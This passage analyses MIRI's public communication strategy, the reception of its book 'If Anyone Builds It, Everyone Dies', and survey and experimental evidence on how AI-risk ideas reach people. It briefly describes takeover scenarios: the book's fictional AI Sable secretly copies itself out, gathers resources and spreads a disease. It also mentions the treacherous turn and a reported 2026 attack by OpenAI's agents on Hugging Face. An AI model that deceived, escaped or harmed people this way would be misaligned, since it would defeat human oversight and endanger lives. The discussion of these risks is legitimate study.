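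MIRI repeated the new strategy to subscribers in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first issue since July 2022.

### Blunt on purpose

Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, published a more detailed plan in May 2024. She wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss, and to convince the major powers to shut down work on the most advanced AI systems.

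Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, and the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. She hoped to keep talking to very technical people too, because they were the ones who could hold MIRI to a high standard. She didn't expect to convince a supermajority of the people officials would recognise as AI experts, and didn't think MIRI needed to. In 2011 Muehlhauser had wanted MIRI to publish in journals partly so that academics would take it seriously. Duleba's channels were op-eds, podcasts and interviews, with books and videos to come, and she didn't mention journals.

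Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that many organisations already were, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences recognise political talk and discount it, and that a softened message could never lead to a measure as drastic as a shutdown. She accepted that some people would stop inviting MIRI. A commenter pointed out that the experts who advise caution presumably know that audiences discount political talk, and still advise it. Duleba offered no test of whether MIRI's approach would work.

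Duleba divided MIRI's output into "waves", the interviews and social media posts that follow the news, and "rocks", which stay useful for years. Someone might hear about AI risk on a talk show, look up a book, and then subscribe to a newsletter. MIRI needed more rocks, so she planned a new website, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for the details the book would leave out. She also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limiting what MIRI could do. The communications team was short-staffed too, with two people at the start of 2024, according to MIRI's recap of that year.

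Matthew Barnett, who had earlier argued that GPT-4 undermined MIRI's view of human values, was the first to object. He said MIRI's case for near-certain doom was a poor basis for closing an industry because it relied on analogies and made no new predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* answered that theories in which things go well also make no distinctive predictions until it is too late, so the lack of a test counts equally against both. His logic is sound, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether to ban something now and can't check either theory.

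Another commenter said that most of MIRI's work was "either secret or old papers". The 2018 policy reduced MIRI's credibility because it left so little recent research public. This mattered little while MIRI wrote for people who already knew its staff, but strangers had less reason to trust it.

A longer dispute concerned the claim that misaligned AI would kill *everyone*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that an AI might spare many people because keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. He estimated that if a misaligned AI took complete control, there would be a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad. He wanted MIRI to speak of "high fractions of humanity". Duleba didn't expect audiences to find the survival of some people reassuring. She also disliked his alternative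 wording, that AI might violently take over the world, because it sounded like a *Terminator* film in which humans win. Another commenter accused her of leaving out an argument because she didn't trust listeners to reason about it, which would conflict with MIRI's promise of candour. Most voters would want to prevent a billion deaths as well as extinction, but by saying "everyone" MIRI took on a stronger claim that it had to defend. It soon put the word on the cover of a book.

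### Why a trade book

Soares announced the book in May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, and Little, Brown, a large American trade publisher, released it that September. A trade publisher could get the argument into bookshops and newspaper reviews, and give broadcasters a reason to invite the authors. MIRI could do very little of that with a forum post or a journal article.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander thought the world definitely needed another introduction to the dangers of AI, because people who read a lot have no idea how little information everyone else gets. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee conceded that some people find Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting or arrogant, but promised that this book didn't condescend. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had listed rudeness among the mistakes he had made in the Sequences.

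In the first of the book's three parts, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training rewards behaviour, and nobody can inspect the system to see what goals it has ended up with. They compare this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for having surviving children and produced people who like sweet food and invent sweeteners with no calories. Soares had used the same comparison in 2018, with ice cream and birth control. They argue that a superintelligence that had picked up strange goals in this way would use the resources people need to live. They think people would get only one try, because a failed attempt would leave nobody to learn from it.

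The second part is a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company trains. Sable secretly copies itself outside the company, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. The book presents this as one example of how things could go. As with *AI 2027*, a reader who finds one step silly may reject the general argument too, but people who can't picture how a computer program could hurt them may need a story.

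In the third part, the authors propose a treaty under which governments would monitor powerful computer chips and stop anyone from using them to build more capable AI. They also want to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. In 2018 MIRI had held back only its own ideas, for fear of where they might lead, but its leaders now wanted every country to apply a similar rule to everyone.

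### Selling the book

Shops and bestseller lists usually count preorders as sales in the week a book comes out, so an author with a loyal following can concentrate months of demand into that week. MIRI's supporters asked people to order early. Soares asked readers with large social media followings to discuss the book at release, and offered to coordinate the timing with them on the publicists' advice. He also asked people with famous friends to approach those friends for endorsements, preferably before 30 May so that the publisher could print the endorsements on the book.

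Commenters on *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* said that people usually ignore the praise on a book jacket, but that a title like this one makes them wonder whether the author is a crank, and a respected name is a quick way to check. The endorsers listed on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for the book include Max Tegmark, who had been campaigning on the subject since 2014, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. Schneier and Spaulding are more informative endorsers because they came from outside the field, but neither of them endorsed the claim in the title. Schneier praised a sober and readable book about real risks, and Spaulding said the issue demanded attention.

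The website also lists the book's media coverage, which ranged from NPR and the BBC to *War Room*, the show hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Soares gave far more of the interviews than Yudkowsky did, so MIRI had found its other spokesperson. On release day, MIRI posted questions for reading groups and offered to help the groups, possibly with free copies.

According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for print and e-book nonfiction combined and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. That was better than *Superintelligence*, which had made the top 25 among nonfiction e-books. One reader asked what the ranking meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. It meant the book had outsold nearly all other nonfiction for a week in which its supporters had arranged to buy it. Reaching that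 part of the hardcover list typically takes several thousand copies, and a book can do it without selling many more afterwards. The ranking still helps, because shops stock bestsellers and the publisher can print the word on the cover. The book's Apple Books page opens with it, and shows an average rating of 4.7 out of five from 78 people.

Far more people must have heard the book's title than read the book. The title states the whole conclusion, which makes it good publicity, but someone who hears only the title gets none of the reasoning and may think it is an exaggeration.

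### Reviews

Critics disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual and to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future had a duty to read it. The *New Yorker* listed it among the year's best books.

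Readers with academic training focused on rigour. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, complained in the *Atlantic* that the book didn't make a scientific case based on evidence. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, takes AI risk very seriously but found the argument disappointing. He thought it relied too much on the comparison with evolution, because developers, unlike evolution, can watch how a system behaves in many different situations and correct it.

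The authors would answer with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it no longer has to. The main disagreement is whether lessons from today's systems carry over to much more powerful ones. If they do, developers can improve the systems step by step, and MacAskill is right. If they don't, having only one try, as the authors describe, is a real danger. A referee would have asked for more on this than fits in a short book for general readers. MIRI's online reference goes into it further, but only the most interested readers are likely to look there.

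Teachers have begun to use the book too. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, has a page called *AI Ethics* that rephrases the book's title as a question. Its reading list includes the book alongside *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who regard much of the talk about superintelligence as hype. The site's editors evidently consider the book's argument worth discussing, but that doesn't mean they accept it.

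### After September 2025

Duleba wrote in 2024 that the only measure of success that really mattered was whether people survive. In the meantime, she hoped to see more visitors to MIRI's website and to hear that its materials had helped people talking to policymakers. She would count it as failure if MIRI still depended on the same few people or the book had stalled. By that modest standard the book succeeded, since MIRI finished it on time and Soares did most of the tour. But it has not achieved its purpose. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) still considered a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced research, and no government has yet agreed to the treaty that the book calls for.

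It is much harder to say whether the book changed anyone's mind, because others were campaigning at the same time. On 22 October 2025, five weeks after publication, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Bannon signed it. The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. Pollsters questioned people about two weeks after the book came out, but a single poll can't show a change, and few respondents can have read the book.

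By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI had been lobbying them since before the book came out. In Washington, the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that would make companies submit advanced systems for testing, including for loss of human control. The book had been out for 13 days, but members of Congress had taken up the issue earlier. The two senators had proposed rules for advanced AI in 2023, and members of a House committee had discussed losing control of superintelligent AI at a hearing in June 2025.

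Researchers' opinions had also begun to shift before the book came out. Their median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe doubled in an AI Impacts survey nine months earlier.

Events in 2026 make the book's effect even harder to isolate. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by September Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower development. An official who grew alarmed that summer could have been reacting to the attack, to the companies, or to the book, published most of a year earlier. The book may have made people readier to see the attack as a warning, but finding out would require interviewing those officials.

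MIRI could have collected better evidence from the reading groups that it was offering free copies to. It could have asked members how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was before the first meeting and again a few months after the last. Group members are keener than most readers, so their answers would have overstated the book's typical effect, but they would still have been more informative than its place on a bestseller list.

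## What surveys and experiments show about each route

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked one group of people about the Sequences, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and *Superintelligence* to decide what to fund next. Admirers of each text have claimed that it brought valuable people into the field, usually based on people they knew.

### Open Philanthropy's hand-picked sample

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the survey between September and November 2020. It was for people doing, or likely to do, what Open Philanthropy calls longtermist work, which aims to make the far future go well, often by reducing risks from AI or engineered pandemics. They asked well-connected advisers in these fields to name people with especially promising careers. The rough test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut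 out of the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got answers from 217.

A response rate of about 90 percent is very high for a questionnaire that took most people around three hours. It doesn't make the sample representative, because the funder's own contacts had chosen whom to invite, and some of those contacts worked at organisations that the questions covered. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61 percent of respondents had studied at one of fifteen top universities and that 39 percent had a doctorate or were working on one.

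Rose and Zabel had hoped to survey recent recruits, but on average their respondents had first encountered these ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influence they described dates from 2015 to 2018. The survey is therefore informative about the novel and *Superintelligence*, but less so about the early years of the Sequences, and it predates *AI 2027* and MIRI's book.

Rose read each person's account of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as LessWrong's rationality and Bostrom's work on extinction, and tagged it with up to three sources. Personal contact was the most common source. A friend, partner or relative was central to about 26 percent of these encounters, and another person played some part in 36 percent. No individual had introduced more than two respondents, so a few recruiters did not account for these introductions.

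Slate Star Codex and Bostrom's work each introduced fewer people than school and university classes, which Open Philanthropy puts at only 4 percent. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel did somewhat better here than in a larger survey of effective altruists that year, where together they accounted for about 8 percent. Rose was surprised by how many people named Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, which offered readers no institute to join. It got half as many mentions as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

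These shares depend on how Rose divided the credit. If a friend casually mentioned the novel and the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. He credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a lot to the experience. He reasoned that anyone could have recommended the novel, but no other book would have had the same effect. That is sensible, but he admitted that the distinction might be a mistake, and someone who disagreed would have given more credit to friends and less to books.

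### Four ways of asking what mattered

The text that introduces someone to an idea may not be the one that persuades them. Rose and Zabel therefore also asked what had most increased each person's ability to do good, and Open Philanthropy compared four measures.

| What Rose and Zabel measured | What it picks up | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The four biggest factors in a person's life, without prompting | Large influences of any kind | Books compete with things like a supportive family |
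| Any mention of a text in the same answers | Moderate influences on many people | A passing remark counts as much as a turning point |
| Ratings of 34 listed organisations, texts and meeting places | Small effects and harmful ones | The list reminds people of things they might otherwise have left out |
| The three most helpful items on that list | Large influences among the listed items | Anything missing from the list does badly |

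About 62 percent of the 867 answers to the unprompted question were neither specific people nor any of the 34 items, and many had nothing to do with effective altruism. Accounts in which a reader picks up a book and changes career therefore leave out the large influence that the reader's upbringing and temperament already had.

For the ratings, Rose turned each answer into points and added them up. Someone who said that LessWrong had slightly hindered them (−1) and also helped them (+3) contributed:

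(−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point

This counts a mixed experience as mildly good. That may be fair for the total, but it hides the harm, so he also reported negative answers separately.

Among the 34 items, organisations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 percent, and groups and forums 10 to 20 percent. When people could also name individuals they had talked to, the share for written works fell to about 15 percent and individuals got about 30 percent. These figures somewhat understate the influence of writing, because forums counted as meeting places and organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute influenced people largely through what their staff published.

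Rose found that the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky did well on several measures, as did Peter Singer's writings, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong did as well on some measures and worse on others. Bostrom's works did well even though he introduced very few people, so many respondents must have come to him after something else had caught their attention. Counting only first encounters would therefore make his book seem to have had almost no influence.

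Rose also weighted the answers by how valuable he and his advisers thought each respondent's career would be. OpenAI did much better after weighting, because its employees had high weights and tended to say that working there had increased their positive impact. Many people now worried about AI risk would dispute that they had more positive impact by working there. Open Philanthropy told readers mostly to ignore its own good score, since it was asking the questions and knew who was answering. The same doubt applies to the scores of organisations it funded, because respondents who hoped for a grant had little reason to criticise its earlier choices.

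### The Effective Altruism Survey

The larger comparison is Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, that year's edition of a questionnaire open to anyone in the movement. It asked people to choose the one place where they first heard about effective altruism, and 1,912 answered. The 2024 edition had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

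| First source | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Effective Altruism Survey, 2020 | Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | About 26% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| LessWrong | Somewhat more than in the larger survey | About 8%, including the novel | Under 10%, including the novel |
| Slate Star Codex, later Astral Codex Ten | 4% or less | About 5% | 8.4% |
| Sources allowed per person | Up to three | One | One |

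The Open Philanthropy column can't be compared directly with the others because Rose could count more than one source per person, while respondents to the larger survey had to pick one. He gave more than one tag in about 15 percent of cases, so his percentages add up to more than 100.

A rough correction is possible. If each of those cases had exactly two tags, there were 1.15 tags per person, and the share of all tags that went to personal contact was:

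26 ÷ 1.15 = 22.6 percent

That is still well above 16.3. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, because a share of 26 percent among 217 people has a margin of error of about six points. For the smaller categories, chance can explain nearly all of the gap. A commenter calculated that Rose's 4 percent for classes was compatible with a true figure from 2.1 to 7.7 percent. The gap for LessWrong and the novel may be just as uncertain.

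The two surveys also sort sources differently. Rose had separate tags for the novel and for Singer. In the larger survey, readers of the novel often ticked LessWrong, and Singer's readers were spread among books, talks and classes. The populations differ even more. Most people in the movement aren't on any funder's list of people with promising careers, and many joined to fight malaria or factory farming. A text that recruits alignment researchers well, as MIRI wanted, could therefore do badly in the larger survey.

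### LessWrong's falling share

One advantage of the larger survey is that its organisers have repeated it since 2014. That year 39.1 percent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 LessWrong's share had fallen below 10 percent, while that of 80,000 Hours had risen from between 3 and 5 percent to almost 16 percent.

Part of the fall in share is real, since the movement acquired a careers service, university groups and podcasts that barely existed in 2014. But the early organisers found respondents partly by posting the questionnaire on LessWrong, and one person involved thought they had probably reached a far larger proportion of LessWrong's readers than of other effective altruists. That would have inflated the early figure. The number of recruits can also hold steady or grow while their share falls, if the total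 grows faster.

The 2024 organisers tested how much this matters by leaving out respondents who had reached the questionnaire through Astral Codex Ten, about 14.6 percent of the total. The share who first heard of effective altruism through that blog fell from 8.4 to 4.6 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, because people who discovered the movement through a blog are the most likely to keep reading it and see the survey link. The true share is probably between the two.

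Results also vary between editions for no obvious reason. Personal contact rose from 16.3 percent in 2020 to 22.6 percent in *EA Survey 2022*, then fell to 17.9 percent in 2024. A change of five or six points is therefore weak evidence for any theory.

In 2024, 111 people said they had first heard of effective altruism from a book, and only five of them named the Harry Potter novel. William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* got 33 mentions. Five is too low because other readers of the novel were counted under LessWrong, but the novel still seems very unlikely to be a main route into the movement today. It could still have been a main route into alignment research ten years ago, which is roughly what Habryka claimed.

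Different routes also attract different people. In 2024, 23.7 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved, and 28.8 percent of men and 13.1 percent of women said the same of Astral Codex Ten. Women credited personal contact more often than men did (52.2 versus 43.3 percent). Respondents could choose several answers, so these figures cover more than first encounters. They fit the complaint that the field's best-known writing has drawn one kind of reader.

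### The people nobody asked

Rose warned that his data are "primarily data about success stories". They include very little about people who read something by Yudkowsky, disliked it, and never came back. Even among those who stayed, organisations and texts linked to rationalist ideas drew negative answers more often than others, though some also had a large positive effect.

Respondents to the larger survey could also name bad influences. Rethink Priorities reports that personal contacts ranked first both for increasing people's impact (38.7 percent) and for harming their involvement (13.2 percent). Wide exposure explains some of this, since almost everyone in the movement has met other members and few people have strong feelings about its newsletter. But Rethink Priorities warned that even if everyone who used something reported a benefit, getting more people to use it might do no good,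 because people avoid things they expect to dislike.

Surveys of people already in a field can mislead because they miss anyone a book put off. Suppose 10 percent of a field of 200 people, or 20 recruits, credit a certain novel for bringing them in. If 10,000 people tried the novel and 2,000 of them came away thinking that only cranks worry about AI, the survey would miss those 2,000, some of whom would otherwise have joined later through a class or a friend.

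| Share of the 2,000 who would otherwise have joined | Recruits gained | Recruits lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 40 | −20 |

In every row, 10 percent of insiders credit the novel. The example also favors the novel by assuming that none of the 20 would have joined without it. If half of them would have, the gain is only 10 people, and it is canceled out if just one in 200 of the readers the novel put off would otherwise have joined. Nobody knows the real numbers for Yudkowsky's novel. They might be excellent, but an insider survey would look the same if they were terrible.

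Surveying the general public doesn't easily solve this, because few respondents would have read the novel. Rethink Priorities polled 4,890 American adults in 2024 about effective altruism and the causes it supports, but a poll of that size would include only about six readers of the novel even if 300,000 American adults had read it. Researchers would do better to start with readers, such as the students who received free copies, and follow up with those who didn't reply.

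Memory also biases survey answers. Rose's respondents had first met these ideas at an average age of about 21, but thought the best age would have been about 16, and only about 3 percent wished they had heard later. These answers seem to support giving books to olympiad students, though Open Philanthropy lists reasons to doubt them, such as people wanting to look as if they had always been sympathetic, or remembering their younger selves as closer to their present views than they were. Rose still considered the answers meaningful evidence for reaching out to schools. But his list was unlikely to include anyone who met the ideas at 16 and found them repellent.

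Refusals can distort a survey too. AI Impacts got usable answers from only about 8 percent of the researchers it contacted for its latest survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an earlier round after reading the questions, many of which he thought took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If people like him refuse more often than worried researchers do, the published estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too high. His refusal alone doesn't show that they do, since worried researchers may also fail to answer, for example because they are too busy.

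### Showing people an article

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by choosing what each participant reads. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, began testing articles and videos about AI when few others did. Alexia Georgiadis (2023) described the method in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*.

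Georgiadis recruited participants online and asked them to name the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and answered again. She calculated a conversion rate, the share of participants who left AI out the first time and included it the second. She also asked how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction. The material led some people to add AI to their lists, so a few minutes of reading can at least make some people consider AI an extinction risk.

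A weakness of this design is that participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find, because they answer a question about extinction, see an item about AI and extinction, and then answer the same question again. Some will change their answers to match. A group that saw an unrelated video and answered the same questions twice would show how many people change their answers anyway. Ranking the items also takes many participants, since an experimenter needs about 350 people per article to reliably tell a conversion rate of 30 percent from one of 40 percent.

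The Observatory also used the opening question to track awareness over time. It found that the share of Americans who named AI without prompting rose from about 7 percent in December 2022 to about 12 percent in April 2023. Repeated polls like these can show a change, unlike the single poll that came out a few weeks after MIRI's book. But in those months ChatGPT was new, a well-publicised open letter called for a pause in AI development, and *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them.

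Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used a stronger design in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, present harms such as bias, or benefits. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the results. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe throughout.

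For individual readers, that result answers a common accusation against the whole campaign, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Readers can easily worry about both. But an experiment on individual readers can't show what happens in a legislature with limited time or a newspaper with limited space. Kamala Harris's objection at the British summit was about what governments choose to work on.

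Both experiments measured opinions soon after people had read something, when the effect is likely to be largest. The closest good evidence on how fast such effects fade comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with people in Britain about political questions. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. A conversation is more engaging than a headline, so the effect of headlines about AI may well fade faster. But people who keep hearing about AI in the news may have the effect renewed every week.

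At Harvard in March 2026, researchers questioned an audience before and after Nate Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and discussed objections with a moderator. The audience had come by choice and listened for more than a few minutes, which is closer to how people really encounter the argument. But the study had no comparison group. The audience was also far more worried than AI researchers are, so the talk's effect on them may not show how it would affect others, such as civil servants.

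No experiment seems to have compared the four routes by giving similar groups a blog post, a story, a trade book chapter and a peer-reviewed paper that make the same argument. Gates and Burns came closest when they ranked eight introductions for machine-learning researchers, but they mostly measured how much readers liked and agreed with the texts. Experiments on fiction have used stories about subjects other than AI risk.

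Career changes are even harder to study, because so few readers make them. Suppose one person in 1,000 would take up work on AI risk anyway, and a book doubles that to two. An experimenter would need about 23,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Experiments therefore measure opinions, and the evidence on careers comes from surveys. The experiments can help a campaigner who wants to persuade voters, but one who wants to recruit a few dozen researchers has to rely on the accounts of people who have already entered the field.

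### What officials read and what they cite

Officials are also a small audience, and few will take part in experiments. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, discussed this problem in its 2024 fundraising appeal. It counted about 20 million additional unique users since 2017, with a peak in 2023, but said such figures were far from enough to show that the site did good. It expected most of the site's effect to come through a very small number of powerful readers, and claimed that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from the site.

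An organisation asking for donations has an incentive to make such a claim. But the appeal also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. He said he was struck by how closely the risks people in China wanted to discuss resembled a list in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. His hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI were talking about self-replicating AI systems and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

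Clifford added that he didn't know how much of the resemblance was cause and effect, and mentioned unofficial meetings between experts from different countries as one possible channel. By then the same terms also appeared in papers and company reports, so a Chinese researcher could have learned them without opening a forum. His testimony is still better evidence than the traffic figures, because he was in the room and wasn't trying to raise money for the site.

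Another approach is to count what official documents cite. Yian Yin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Coevolution of Policy and Science During the Pandemic*, using a database that links policy documents from many countries to the research they cite. They found that officials drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed papers that other scientists also cited often. People who want alignment researchers to publish in journals could reasonably cite this finding.

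The finding applies poorly to AI because medicine has strong habits of peer review, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly read preprints. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio for a group of governments and first published in full in January 2025, also cites many preprints. This suggests that a paper on AI needs to look like research and be easy to find, but doesn't need to have been peer-reviewed.

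The more basic problem is that these databases look for scholarly papers and official reports. They usually have no entry for a blog post or a novel, so their citation counts can show how journals compare, but not whether officials rely more on journals or on LessWrong. Officials also cite sources they can defend, so one who reads *AI 2027* and then asks for a briefing will probably receive a document full of papers. J. D. Vance's reading of the scenario is public knowledge only because he talked about it in an interview.

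Lightcone's appeal cites Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, on how a LessWrong post affected the British government's response to the pandemic. Yin and colleagues studied the same emergency, but their method would have missed the post's effect even if his account is entirely accurate.
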